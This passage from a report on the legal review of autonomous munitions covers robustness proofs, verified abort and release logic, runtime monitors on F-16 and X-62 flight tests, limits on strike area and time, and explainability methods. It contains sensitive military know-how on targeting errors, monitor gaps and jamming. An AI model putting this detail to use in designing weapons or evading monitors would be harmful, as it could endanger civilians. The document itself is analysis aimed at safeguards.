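Suppose the model labels each of 3,000 noisy copies "tank". By the rule of three, *p* is at least 99.9% with 95% confidence. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and *σ* is 0.25, *R* is 0.25 × 3.09, or about 0.77. In an image of 10,000 pixels, that covers a change of about two grey levels in every pixel, but not turning one pixel from black to white, which is a distance of 1.

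The method works for a network of any size, since it only has to run the network. But the guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, so the munition would have to classify many noisy copies of each frame in flight. More noise gives a larger *R* but hides the details that distinguish tanks from trucks.

### How far the verifiers have got

An early target was ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 units and five inputs that describe the positions and movements of two aircraft. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues published ten properties for these networks. One requires that a network never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. The original proof attempts took between seconds and days, and some never finished. The 2026 competition allowed under two minutes for each.

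Thirteen tools took part that year. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. This rate is a better measure of the tools than of what armies could verify, because the people who propose problems keep them within the tools' reach. The largest network had 138 million parameters, but it came with only 18 problems, and in some of them only one pixel could change. In the object-detection set, the organisers had replaced most of a standard model with a much smaller one that takes images of 52 by 52 pixels. In another set, the tools had to determine whether a classifier's answer stays the same when the camera moves, in some cases by only a hundredth of a millimetre.

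Developers can also train a network to make proofs about it easier to find. The table shows three such networks, tested on small photographs of everyday objects.

| Data set | Largest change per pixel, in grey levels | Right on unaltered images | Right, with a proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| TinyImageNet | 1 | 41.2% | 27.8% |

The best ordinary model in Bunzel's comparison correctly classified 99.5% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images. The network in the top row makes about 33 times as many errors on the same images, so an army that used it would give up a great deal of accuracy for a guarantee that covers changes of two grey levels.

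A verifier can also be wrong. Eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one incorrect answer or reported a violation without a valid counterexample. The winner did so once, and the fourth-place tool did so 94 times. Ladner and colleagues want to eventually require tools to output proofs that a separate program can check. Reviewers should want this too, because without such proofs they have to trust the verifier as well as the weapon.

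### From pixels to buses

Suppose a verifier proves that a munition's image classifier is locally robust for one thermal image of a tank. The proof covers images that differ from that one by up to two grey levels per pixel, and to a person they all show the same tank from the same angle. A picture of a bus differs by far more, so the proof doesn't show whether the munition will strike buses. It also doesn't cover images of the tank's other side or of the tank under a net.

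Starting from a picture of a bus doesn't fix this. Local robustness only requires the answer to stay the same, so a model that mistakes the bus for a tank can still be provably robust. The result could be of some use if testers supply the right label, as they did for the last column of the table. They might prove that for 2,900 of 3,000 filmed civilian vehicles, no sensor noise up to two grey levels makes the model classify the vehicle as a tank. A commander estimating expected harm could stop worrying about that much noise for those vehicles, but would still rely on the sample for every vehicle the testers didn't film.

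A reviewer would like to prove that the munition never strikes a civilian object. To attempt this proof, a verifier needs a formula that separates civilian objects from military ones by their pixels. No such formula exists, because that status can depend on how an object is being used, as in the ICRC's example of a bus that temporarily carries soldiers.

In some of the competition's problems, a second network generates the images, which makes it possible to prove more meaningful properties. One such network draws the view from a car's camera with another vehicle at a chosen distance, so a proof can cover a range of distances. A similar generator might let a verifier cover a tractor from every angle, which would be much closer to what a reviewer needs. But as with a simulated test, the proof would hold only for tractors as the generator draws them.

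### Proving the limits instead

The ordinary software around the model is easier to reason about, and some of its rules are close to the law's questions about limits and cancellation. A developer could aim to prove this about every release of the weapon:

release at time *t* ⇒ the estimated position is inside the approved area, *t* is before the deadline, and the munition has received no abort command

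The proof doesn't have to assume anything about the classifier's output. If the surrounding code checks the three conditions before each release, the rule holds even if the model classifies every bus as a tank. The proof therefore works for a network of any size and remains valid after retraining, as long as the surrounding code stays the same. The rule is short enough for a lawyer to read with an engineer's help, and an army can run the proof checker itself.

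The rule refers to the estimated position, not the true one. If tests show that the navigation error never exceeds 200 metres, the code can keep the estimate at least 200 metres inside the boundary, and the proof then covers the true position too. But if a drone loses its satellite signal, like the one on the contested border, its error could exceed 200 metres within seconds. A proof that the munition obeys every abort command it receives also doesn't ensure that operators can abort the attack, because the enemy may have jammed the radio.

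### The fall in the cost of proof

Until recently such proofs were rare because they took so much labour. The standard example is seL4, the core of an operating system, with about 8,700 lines of code. Experts took years to prove that the code does exactly what its specification requires, according to *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026). In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expected AI to reduce this labour, partly because a proof checker rejects invalid proofs, so a model's errors along the way don't matter.

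Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which the AI model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. The team started with fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of random inputs to see whether it crashes. They turned each test into a statement that, for all inputs under 64 megabytes, the program ends normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion. Claude wrote the proofs, and a proof checker called Rocq accepted them. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The proofs ran to about 180 million lines, and Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzz tests had missed, according to OpenNET's Russian-language report *Аnthropic развивает технику для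 формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026).

Other results from the same autumn support this. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude wrote a computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days, a task a group of mathematicians had been working on since 2024. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof covering a whole Linux program on x86, the type of processor in most PCs. These results make it much harder for an arms manufacturer to argue that proving its abort code correct would take too long.

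Deciding what to prove and checking that the mathematics matches the machine still take a lot of work. Tolmach and Klaus give an example of how a formal statement can differ from the intended claim. Researchers asked an AI system to formalise the false claim that if 3^*x* = 5, then 3^(*x*+2) = 51 (the right answer is 45). The system made *x* a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3^*x* = 5, so the condition never holds and the formal version of the false claim can be proved.

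The same could happen with a weapon. Suppose the specification requires a munition to turn away within a second of authenticating an abort command. Software that never authenticates any command would satisfy this requirement, even though the munition could not be stopped. Reviewers should therefore also ask for proof that the software authenticates valid commands.

A proof of even a well-chosen statement covers only the part of the machine that the mathematics describes. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) reports what happened when Claude attacked a compression program that came with a proof of correctness. In 105 million runs, Claude found no memory errors in the program itself, but it found two bugs in parts that the proof didn't cover. The proofs for the 123 libraries likewise assume a single-threaded program on a simplified RISC-V processor. They don't account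 for hardware faults, which matter more in a munition that shakes, heats up and gets jammed than in a server.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to extend proof from software to AI's effects on the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) defines an approach with three components. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification if the world model is accurate. The guarantee may be a proof or an upper bound on the probability of a violation.

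For the munition, the world model might be that at most 50 civilian vehicles cross the area before the deadline and that each has at most a 0.1% chance of being mistaken for a tank. The specification might allow at most a 5% chance of striking any of these vehicles. The chances add up to at most 50 × 0.1% = 5%, so the munition meets the specification. This bound holds even if the errors tend to occur together. A commander could use such a figure to estimate expected harm.

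The physicist Max Tegmark argues in the talk *Provably Safe AI* that selling highly capable AI without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, as selling drugs without them is. Drug companies get their bounds from trials, so the comparison, though fair, supports testing at least as much as proof.

Andrew Dickson objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that physics, chemistry and biology have no near-complete set of symbolic rules, and that nobody could collect accurate enough data about the starting conditions. In the example, the arithmetic is trivial, and all the difficulty is in justifying the figures of 50 vehicles and 0.1%. Martinez Suñe replied that Dickson had misdescribed the approach, which doesn't promise a failure rate of zero and allows specifications that contain probabilities. That description of the 2024 paper is accurate, but it doesn't show where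 a trustworthy 0.1% would come from.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, considers some of the proposals far beyond current science. He welcomes formally verified software but not as a substitute for AI safety research. Supporters answered both critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. One commenter there called it "risible" to claim that anyone could build a world model that includes everything that might happen and still yields a useful guarantee. Another agreed with the first about most of the plan but thought that AI could do a lot for software security, which the proofs for the 123 libraries have since confirmed.

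The usefulness of a cautious world model depends on where the weapon flies. A car at 120 kilometres an hour covers 20 kilometres in ten minutes, so a model that allows for anything a driver might do has to assume that every car within 20 kilometres could reach the target area in that time. Near a town, such a model would rule out nearly every attack. In open desert or far out at sea, it might show that no civilian can arrive before the deadline, so the commander wouldn't need to predict how drivers behave.

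A weapon with a formal guarantee still needs monitoring while it runs, because the guarantee depends on assumptions that can fail in flight. If the proof assumes a navigation error below 200 metres, the munition needs a way to detect when the error exceeds that limit, and something safe to do when it does. The same critical commenter approved of monitoring AI systems while they run, but thought it would be pointless for anyone who believed they had a guarantee.

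## Runtime monitoring and built-in limits

Runtime assurance is the usual way to monitor and correct a machine while it runs. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a safety filter between a controller that has not been fully verified and the machine it steers.

### A monitor, a boundary and a backup

In the simplest version, the software repeats four steps many times a second:

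1. The main controller, which may be a neural network or a human pilot, proposes an action.
2. A monitor works out whether a backup manoeuvre could still keep the machine within its limits after that action.
3. If it could, the action goes ahead unchanged.
4. If it couldn't, the backup takes over with a simple manoeuvre that engineers have verified in advance.

The monitor has to intervene early enough to keep the machine from reaching the limit. In Hobbs and colleagues' example, a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour hasn't hit anything yet, but braking can no longer prevent the crash.

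For a winged munition approaching the edge of its approved area, the backup could be a turn. At speed *V* and bank angle *φ*, the turn has a radius of

*R* = *V*² / (*g* tan *φ*)

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. At 100 kilometres an hour and a bank of 45 degrees, *R* is about 79 metres, so a munition flying straight at the edge has to start turning at least 79 metres before it. A navigation error of up to 200 metres raises that to 279 metres, and a tailwind of 10 metres a second adds about 50 more.

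The monitor doesn't depend on how the main controller works, so a proof about the monitor's code still holds after the controller is retrained, like the proof of the release rule in the previous section. But the monitor has to run where a crash in the learned software can't stop it, and its guarantee is only as reliable as its model of how the machine moves.

### Ground-collision avoidance in the F-16

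The best-documented example is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which entered service on US Air Force F-16s in 2014. Pilots who black out or become disoriented can fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground, and such crashes account for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*. The system uses the aircraft's position, performance and a digital terrain map to predict where a recovery maneuver would take it. If the predicted path comes too close to the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5g.

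In May 2016 a student pilot passed out over Arizona while turning at nearly 9g. His aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. He did not respond to the cockpit's pull-up warning or his instructor's shouts over the radio. Auto GCAS recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the automatic ground collision avoidance system, credited it with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft by about 2019. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives totals of 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, and states that the system can prevent 98% of ground collisions. According to Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, the 98% figure is a design target based on past accidents.

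### Flight tests of monitors and of learned controllers

Auto GCAS supervises human pilots, and so did a monitor that the Air Force tested on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 for trying out flight software. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, report on five flights in September 2024 in which the pilot deliberately tried to break limits on position, altitude and g-force. Their system, Guardrails, blends the pilot's command with the backup's instead of switching between them:

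command = (1 − *λ*) × pilot + *λ* × backup, with *λ* = e^(−*βh*)

Here *h* measures how much room is left before the backup could no longer keep the aircraft within its limits, and *β* is a constant that sets how sharply the system intervenes. When *h* is large, *λ* is close to 0 and the pilot flies normally. At the boundary, *λ* is 1 and the backup, a level 180-degree turn, has full control.

Guardrails passed all 14 tests. The aircraft never crossed the virtual fence, and it stayed between 18,700 and 22,700 feet while the pilot tried to push through both limits. It exceeded the g-force limits by fractions of a g because the real controls responded in a more complicated way than those in the system's model. The model also left out wind. A legal reviewer should therefore check that a munition's safety margin is larger than the amount by which it overshot its limits in flight tests.

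Learned controllers have flown the X-62 too. Edwards Air Force Base reported dogfights against crewed F-16s in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. The team had changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 flights. At that pace, it would be very hard to verify the whole system again after every change. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* describes tests in April 2026 in which an AI agent used live infrared data to intercept another aircraft. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts of a T-38 jet over eight flights, but does not give the number of failed attempts.

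These results are weak evidence of how well a monitor would restrain a learned weapon, because the X-62 relies on a person as its last safeguard and a munition has nobody on board. Test pilots on the X-62 can disengage the AI agent, according to The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026). *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) explains that the aircraft also has automatic safety trips, which hand control to a safety pilot.

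The closest published test of a monitor supervising a learned controller is in *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024), where a neural network trained by trial and error flew a simulated X-62. Once the researchers had tuned the monitor, it prevented collisions and breaches of the virtual fence. In April 2026, the Air Force also tested rules for keeping autonomous aircraft within user-set limits, but Kohler gives no results.

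### Position, pictures and targets

Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) accepts that a learned component may still behave unexpectedly, but argues that a monitor can stop this behavior from affecting safety. This is plausible when the behavior would take an aircraft outside its position or speed limits. But a monitor that checks only position and time would not stop a munition that mistakes a tractor for a tank, because the munition can fly straight to the tractor without leaving the approved area or missing its deadline.

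A reviewer's confidence in a monitor should therefore depend on what it checks. Checks on the platform, such as its position, flight time and remaining fuel, are the most dependable because instruments measure these quantities directly, without a classifier, and testers can measure the instruments' error. Hobbs and colleagues also recommend checking for missing signals and implausible readings, so that the monitor can detect a failed instrument.

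Position is the weakest of these measurements because an enemy can jam or fake satellite signals. A clock can set a second limit without satellites. A munition that flies at 100 kilometres an hour and must end its flight after ten minutes can't travel more than about 17 kilometres from its launch point in still air, however wrong its navigation is. A wind of 10 metres a second could add 6 kilometres.

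Checks on the model's inputs vary more. Ordinary code can detect a black or frozen picture, but detecting an unfamiliar object requires the methods described under uncertainty estimation, which can fail to flag a tractor that resembles a tank. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) uses one of those methods, conformal prediction, to warn test pilots before an aircraft breaks a safety limit. It calibrates the alerts on simulated flights, so the stated error rates hold only as far as real flights resemble the simulated ones.

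Checks on whether a target's legal status has changed are the least dependable. Soldiers may have left a targeted bus, or a tank crew may have surrendered, and no instrument measures either fact. *Certified Control* (2021) notes that engineers can trust a system's monitor only if passing its check is sufficient for safety. A check on distance from a boundary can meet that condition, but nobody can write a formula for legal status that does.

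Developers could use a second classifier as the monitor. If it caught 90% of the first one's errors, the share of civilian vehicles that the hypothetical munition mistakes for tanks would fall from 0.1% to 0.01%. But, as with ensembles, two classifiers trained on similar images may share a weakness, such as relying on the ground under a vehicle to identify it. A human with a live picture doesn't have that weakness, but may have only seconds to look.

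### Limits on area, time and number of strikes

Limits that rely on direct measurement are more useful to reviewers. Persi Paoli and colleagues note that the ICRC wants limits on the duration, geographical scope and scale of autonomous attacks. The UN talks have been extended to 2028, as ABC News reported in November, so each state still decides for itself which limits to build in.

The place with 20 tanks and 500 civilian vehicles can illustrate what each limit does. We assume that the tanks are parked, the civilian vehicles arrive at a steady rate over an hour, and both are spread evenly over the area. We also assume that the munitions can search the whole area in 15 minutes and strike everything they classify as a tank until they reach any limit on strikes.

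| Limit | Tanks struck, on average | Civilian vehicles struck, on average | Share of strikes that are wrong | Chance of at least one wrong strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (whole area, one hour) | 19 | 0.5 | 2.6% | 39% |
| A quarter of the area | 4.75 | 0.125 | 2.6% | 12% |
| A quarter of the time | 19 | 0.125 | 0.7% | 12% |
| One strike | 0.97 | 0.026 | 2.6% | 2.6% |

Searching a quarter of the area cuts the expected number of wrong strikes from 0.5 to about 0.125, but the share of strikes that are wrong stays the same because the munitions also find a quarter as many tanks. If the commander ordered four of these searches, one after another, the expected total would return to 0.5. The smaller area still helps the commander, who has fewer roads and houses to check before each search and can call off the remaining searches if something changes.

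A time limit can also lower the share of wrong strikes. It does so here because the tanks are already in place while civilian traffic keeps arriving. If the tanks were arriving too, the share would stay at 2.6%. In either case, a shorter search leaves less time for the commander's information to go out of date.

A limit on the number of strikes caps the number of wrong strikes even if the classifier's error rate is unknown. In the place with 5 tanks and 2,000 civilian vehicles, smoke that raised the error rate to 1% would cause 20 wrong detections on average. With a limit of one strike, the munition would probably still hit a civilian vehicle, but it could hit only one. If each munition destroys itself when it strikes, the commander sets this limit by deciding how many to launch.

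These three limits help answer the legal question about limits and give the commander a basis for estimating expected harm. But a restriction on target types, such as "tanks only", is no more reliable than the model that identifies the tanks.

Engineers also have to prevent the learned component from changing the limits. Under the December 2025 text of the GGE on LAWS, states should ensure that a weapon can't significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning during operations. The reviewer could set the maximum area and time for each type of terrain, and the software could let a commander tighten those limits but not loosen them.

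### Stopping an attack in time

To cancel an attack, the operator has to learn that the facts have changed and send a command that reaches the munition while it can still turn away. A munition flying at 100 kilometres an hour with a turning radius of 79 metres has to start its turn about 75 metres before the target, nearly three seconds before impact, to miss it by 30 metres. The last 500 metres take 18 seconds, so the operator has at most about 15 seconds of that to notice the change, decide and transmit the command, less any delay in the video or radio link. A reviewer can ask testers to time real operators doing this.

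The GGE's draft called for timely deactivation "and/or" a mechanism such as self-destruction. A munition with no radio link could therefore satisfy the measure by destroying itself at a deadline. The deadline would limit the munition's effects, but nobody could stop it earlier in response to new facts.

### Jamming, harmful backups and false alarms

Armies want autonomous weapons partly because they can keep working when an enemy jams the radio link. Developers could require a munition to hold fire unless it receives a new signal at regular intervals, such as every minute, telling it to continue. But the enemy could then stop every attack by jamming the link.

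Limits on area, time and number of strikes work without a radio link, so a reviewer could approve attacks without one if the limits are tight enough. In the earlier example of refugees who enter the search area after ten minutes, a munition with a five-minute deadline would have stopped searching before they arrived. A deadline only helps if the commander has good reason to think no civilians will arrive before it expires. Where they could arrive within a minute or two, such as beside a busy road, the weapon needs a working link.

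A weapon's backup action can itself cause harm. A car can stop and a helicopter can land, but a winged munition carries explosives and has to keep flying until it runs out of fuel. It may be above a village when it destroys itself at the deadline, and if the self-destruct mechanism fails, it may leave a live warhead in a field.

The developers of Auto GCAS ranked their requirements in this order: do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions. The system won't start a recovery if a subsystem it relies on has failed, because a faulty navigation unit could make it roll the aircraft upside down and fly it into the ground.

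For a munition, doing no harm could mean flying to a disposal area that the commander has checked. Suppose it has fuel for an hour and the disposal area is 25 kilometres from the far corner of the search area. In still air the return takes 15 minutes, so it has to leave by minute 45. With a headwind of 10 metres a second, it would have to leave by about minute 36. The monitor can calculate this continuously from position, wind and fuel. If the munition can no longer determine its position, it can't reach the disposal area reliably, so it also needs a way to make the warhead safe before it falls.

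A munition that has broken off an attack should not resume it without a human decision. Otherwise, one that aborted because two sensors disagreed might attack as soon as they happened to agree again.

Crews may switch off a monitor that interrupts them needlessly. Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots and found that they trusted Auto GCAS mainly because it avoided false alarms. In a study described by Hobbs and colleagues, one pilot thought a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off.

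The developers responded by measuring what pilots would tolerate. Pilots flew towards the ground at various angles and speeds, started a recovery when they became uncomfortable, and rated their anxiety. The developers concluded that pilots wouldn't mind an automatic recovery if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. Pilots can also select a mode with smaller safety margins for low flying, or turn the system off.

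Weapon designers could measure crews' tolerance in the same way, but giving crews an off switch like the one in Auto GCAS would be a mistake. A munition's monitor mostly protects people outside the crew, so the crew has less reason to leave it on than a pilot protected by Auto GCAS. Pilots also need an override because a false pull-up could endanger them, whereas a false alarm in a munition usually results only in a lost munition and a missed target.

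A monitor that works well can also encourage people to take more risks. Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots who believe Auto GCAS will always save them may fly more aggressively. A commander might similarly let a munition search closer to a town because it has an abort command, even though the operator has only about 15 seconds to use it.

### What the limits cost the attacker

Tight limits can remove much of a weapon's military value. In the table, searching a quarter of the area means missing three quarters of the tanks. Less is lost if the commander knows roughly where the tanks are. If 15 of the 20 are in one quarter, along with 125 of the civilian vehicles, munitions confined to that quarter would strike about 14 tanks, and the share of wrong strikes would fall from 2.6% to 0.9%.

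Built-in limits most hinder an army that wants to hunt mobile rocket launchers across a wide area behind enemy lines. Its commander doesn't know where the launchers are, so a small search area or a short deadline could defeat the purpose of the attack. But the commander may not know how many civilian vehicles are in the area either, and would then struggle to estimate the expected harm of an unlimited search. Reconnaissance flights could locate the launchers and count the civilian vehicles before any munition takes off. If the launchers are about to fire and there is no time for reconnaissance, a limit on the number of strikes still caps how many civilian vehicles the munitions can hit.

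## Explanations of a model as evidence in a legal review

Interpretability research, which studies a model's internal workings, might reveal what a munition's classifier mistakes for a tank. A monitor can keep the munition inside its area but can't reveal those mistakes. The Pentagon supported this research early. DARPA launched an initiative on explainable AI in 2016, arguing that soldiers would need it to understand, trust and manage their AI partners, as Scott Sullivan recounts in the Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024). A legal reviewer, by contrast, needs evidence that could also count against the weapon.

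### Six ways to explain one tank detector

The model that learned to use churned earth as a clue for tanks gives a tank score of 0.995 to a tank-like outline on churned earth. A reviewer may want to know why.

A **heat map** colours the parts of the image that most affect the score. The simplest kind measures how much the score would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker. Another kind covers one patch at a time and records how far the score drops. For this model, the map should be bright over the tracks in the mud as well as over the vehicle. The map shows where the model is sensitive, but not what it identifies there. *Explainable AI in the military domain* (Wood, 2024) describes two heat maps of the same dog photograph that looked very similar, although one showed the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other the evidence for "transverse flute".

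**Feature attributions** give each clue a number. With Shapley values, a method from game theory, that number is the amount the clue adds to the score, averaged over every order in which the clues could be added. With neither clue, this model's tank score is 0.50. With the ground alone it is 0.96, with the outline alone 0.90, and with both 0.995. The ground adds 0.46 if it comes first and 0.095 if it comes second, an average of 0.28. The outline adds 0.40 if it comes first and 0.035 if it comes second, an average of 0.22. The ground therefore gets 56% of the credit for the increase.

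*Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* used Shapley values to measure how much radar classifiers rely on the background. *Hierarchical Disentanglement-Alignment Network for Robust SAR Vehicle Recognition* (2023) did the same for several networks. The background accounted for 55.71% of the attribution in a network with 16.81 million parameters and 27.69% in one with 0.30 million. The paper calls such values rough estimates.

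A **counterfactual** is a changed input that would have changed the output. If someone edits the image so that the same vehicle stands on a road, the score drops to 0.27. A lawyer can follow this without knowing about neural networks. But someone has to choose the edits. If an algorithm searches for the smallest change instead, it may find a meaningless scatter of pixels.

**Concept tests** check whether a model represents a concept that people can name. Researchers collect images with and without tracks in the mud, then train a small second model, called a probe, to distinguish the two groups using the first model's internal numbers. If the probe succeeds, the first model contains the information, though its tank score may not depend on it. Developers can also build a concept bottleneck model, which first scores named concepts such as "turret" and then classifies the vehicle from those scores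 alone.

Some models are simple enough to read, such as a short list of rules about turrets, barrels and tracks. With such a model, the reviewer could see directly whether mud affects the result. But the weapon would still need a neural network to find the turret in the image, and nobody can read that network.

**Circuit tracing** is an attempt to follow the computation inside the network. A sparse autoencoder represents the network's activity as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers trace how these features influence each other, then switch one off to test whether they traced its influence correctly. Switching off a feature for churned earth should lower this model's score from 0.995 to 0.90. Most of this work has been on language models, not on the kind of image classifiers weapons use.

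*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) rated four families of method by three scientific standards, and none met all three.

| Method | Can its claims be proved wrong? | Are its results reproducible? | Does it predict behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention (which inputs the model weights most) | No | No | No |
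| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

Circuit tracing's poor rating for reproducibility is a serious problem in a legal review. If the army and the manufacturer each traced the same classifier, they might give the reviewer different lists of features, and the reviewer would have no agreed way to choose between them.

### When an explanation counts as evidence

An explanation of a model can be false even when the model performs well. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it identifies everything in the image that substantially affects the model's output, and nothing else.

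People can't tell by eye whether a heat map shows what a network has learned. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues published "sanity checks" for these maps. They replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers, or trained it on random labels, and drew the maps again. A map of what the network has learned should change a lot. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study of breast scans, notes that some methods were insensitive to the parameters or the labels. It also describes a later benchmark by Hooker and colleagues, who removed the features that each method ranked highest and retrained the network. Several methods did about as well as a random ranking.

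Newer tests are not much more reassuring. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 explanation methods on eight image networks, using 1,000 photographs. One test of faithfulness altered small random sets of pixels and checked whether the network's score fell most when the map had marked those pixels as important. The methods' average results ranged from −0.07 to 0.09, where 1 is perfect, and the test could not distinguish the methods from one another. It used 20 sets of pixels per image instead of the usual 100, so a larger test might. Either the maps or the test must be poor, so a developer who reports only this faithfulness result gives a reviewer little evidence of whether the maps are faithful.

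Nishankar and colleagues also measured how much of each map's weight fell on the object in the photograph. The highest result was 60%, compared with 18% for a random map. A high figure isn't necessarily good for a legal review, because if a model relies on mud, a faithful map should put much of its weight outside the vehicle. A developer who picks the method whose maps best fit the vehicles may be picking the one most likely to hide this fault.

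Explanations also have to be stable, so that two nearly identical images get nearly identical maps. On a measure where lower is better, the popular method Grad-CAM++ scored 0.19 on an older type of network and 17.2 on a newer type, largely because of a few extreme images. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* cites studies in which the maps changed when images were altered too slightly for people to see. Results for one network also don't carry over well to another. The correlation between the methods' rankings on different networks averaged 0.35, where 1 would mean identical rankings. A reviewer should therefore ask for tests on the weapon's own network, and for new tests if the developers change the network's design.

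Each heat map explains one image, so maps of 3,000 vehicles support conclusions about other vehicles only if the 3,000 are a fair sample, as with any other test result. Averages can also mislead. If the background gets 28% of the credit on average, it could get 28% for every vehicle, or nearly all of it for a quarter of them and little for the rest.

The most useful check is to change whatever the explanation identifies and see whether the weapon's decision changes. Shaya describes how researchers did this with the MSTAR radar images. In 2018, heat maps for a network with 97.6% accuracy indicated that it relied on the background for six of the ten vehicle types. Another team removed the background from the images, and a trained network's accuracy fell from 98% to 33%. Part of that drop may have come from the editing, since the network had never seen vehicles without a background. A third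 team replaced the background with clutter from elsewhere, and accuracy fell to between 50% and 60%. That result is more useful to a reviewer than the heat maps, because a weapon in a new place will encounter new backgrounds.

Few researchers go this far. CSET's *Key Takeaways from “Putting Explainable AI to the Test”* summarises a review of papers on recommendation systems. CSET found that the papers strongly favour checking whether an explainable system was built to its specification over checking whether it is effective. *Position* (2026) proposes a checklist for such research that includes claims that could be proved false, tests of faithfulness and trials with people in the intended setting. (Fewer than 1% of 18,254 papers on explainability tested it on people, according to Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*.)

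### Finding faults before an army fields the weapon

Suppose the reviewer receives a heat map that is bright over the tracks in the mud. An experienced scout would look at the tracks too, so the map alone doesn't prove a fault. The tracks are misleading only if civilian vehicles that leave similar marks, such as crawler tractors and bulldozers, are on similar ground. The map can help the reviewer choose which vehicles to film next.

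This model mistakes 0.4% of trucks for tanks in test images like those used in training, so testers would need about 750 trucks for a 95% chance of seeing at least one error. On churned earth the rate is 10%, so 30 trucks would give them a 96% chance. If the map was wrong about the model, and the model ignores the ground, the army loses a day of filming.

An unfaithful map therefore does little harm when testers use it to decide what to test. It is much more dangerous as a reason to approve a weapon, because a map that is bright only over the vehicle may come from a method that fails to show how the ground influenced the model's output.

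In *Algorithmic fog of war*, Kwik and van Engers (2021) recommend building in interpretability at this stage, when developers can still fix a fault and reviewers can attach conditions. They cite the Patriot air-defence system, which shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Investigators found that too little effort had gone into discovering the system's weaknesses during design, so its operators didn't know about them.

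Of the five legal questions, this use of explanations helps most with aim, because it can reveal part of the target profile. It can also help with doubt. This model gives a truck-like outline on churned earth a tank score of 0.73, and an explanation could show that the score comes from the ground rather than the vehicle. The commander needs the 10% error rate to estimate expected harm, but that rate comes from filming the trucks rather than from an explanation. Explaining the classifier doesn't help with limits or cancellation, though explaining a learned navigation model might help with limits.

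### Forecasts for conditions nobody has tested

Testers could also use explanations to learn which conditions they can ignore. Ten yes-or-no conditions, such as snow, smoke and dusk, make 1,024 combinations, and testing 3,000 vehicles in each would take about three million trials. If only two of the conditions affected the model, four combinations and 12,000 trials would be enough. But a heat map that highlights two conditions doesn't prove that the other eight never affect the model.

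Testers could check an explanation by having an analyst use it alone to forecast whether the munition will strike in each of 300 new scenes with unfamiliar combinations of conditions. If every forecast is right, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that the rate of wrong forecasts is below 1% for similar scenes. The analyst's forecast should be a strike in about half the scenes, because "it will hold fire" is an easy and usually correct forecast for civilian vehicles. An explanation that passed would be good evidence about aim, and would help a commander estimate expected harm in places that resemble the new scenes.

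A measured pattern can support a forecast even if no one has explained the pattern. Shaya trained a network on radar images taken at some downward angles and tested it on images taken at others. Accuracy averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees. Shaya suggests a plausible physical reason for the decline but hasn't tested it. A radar can measure its own angle, so a weapon could refer the decision to a person whenever that angle is too far from the training angles, as Shaya recommends for image analysis.

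This rule would also help in cases of doubt, because the classifier's output may not reveal the problem. In another of Shaya's experiments, the network was trained on images of most vehicle types at the test angle, but on images of a few types only at an angle 45 degrees away. It misidentified 89.5% of the test images of those few types as one of the types it had been trained on at the test angle.

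### Investigating an incident

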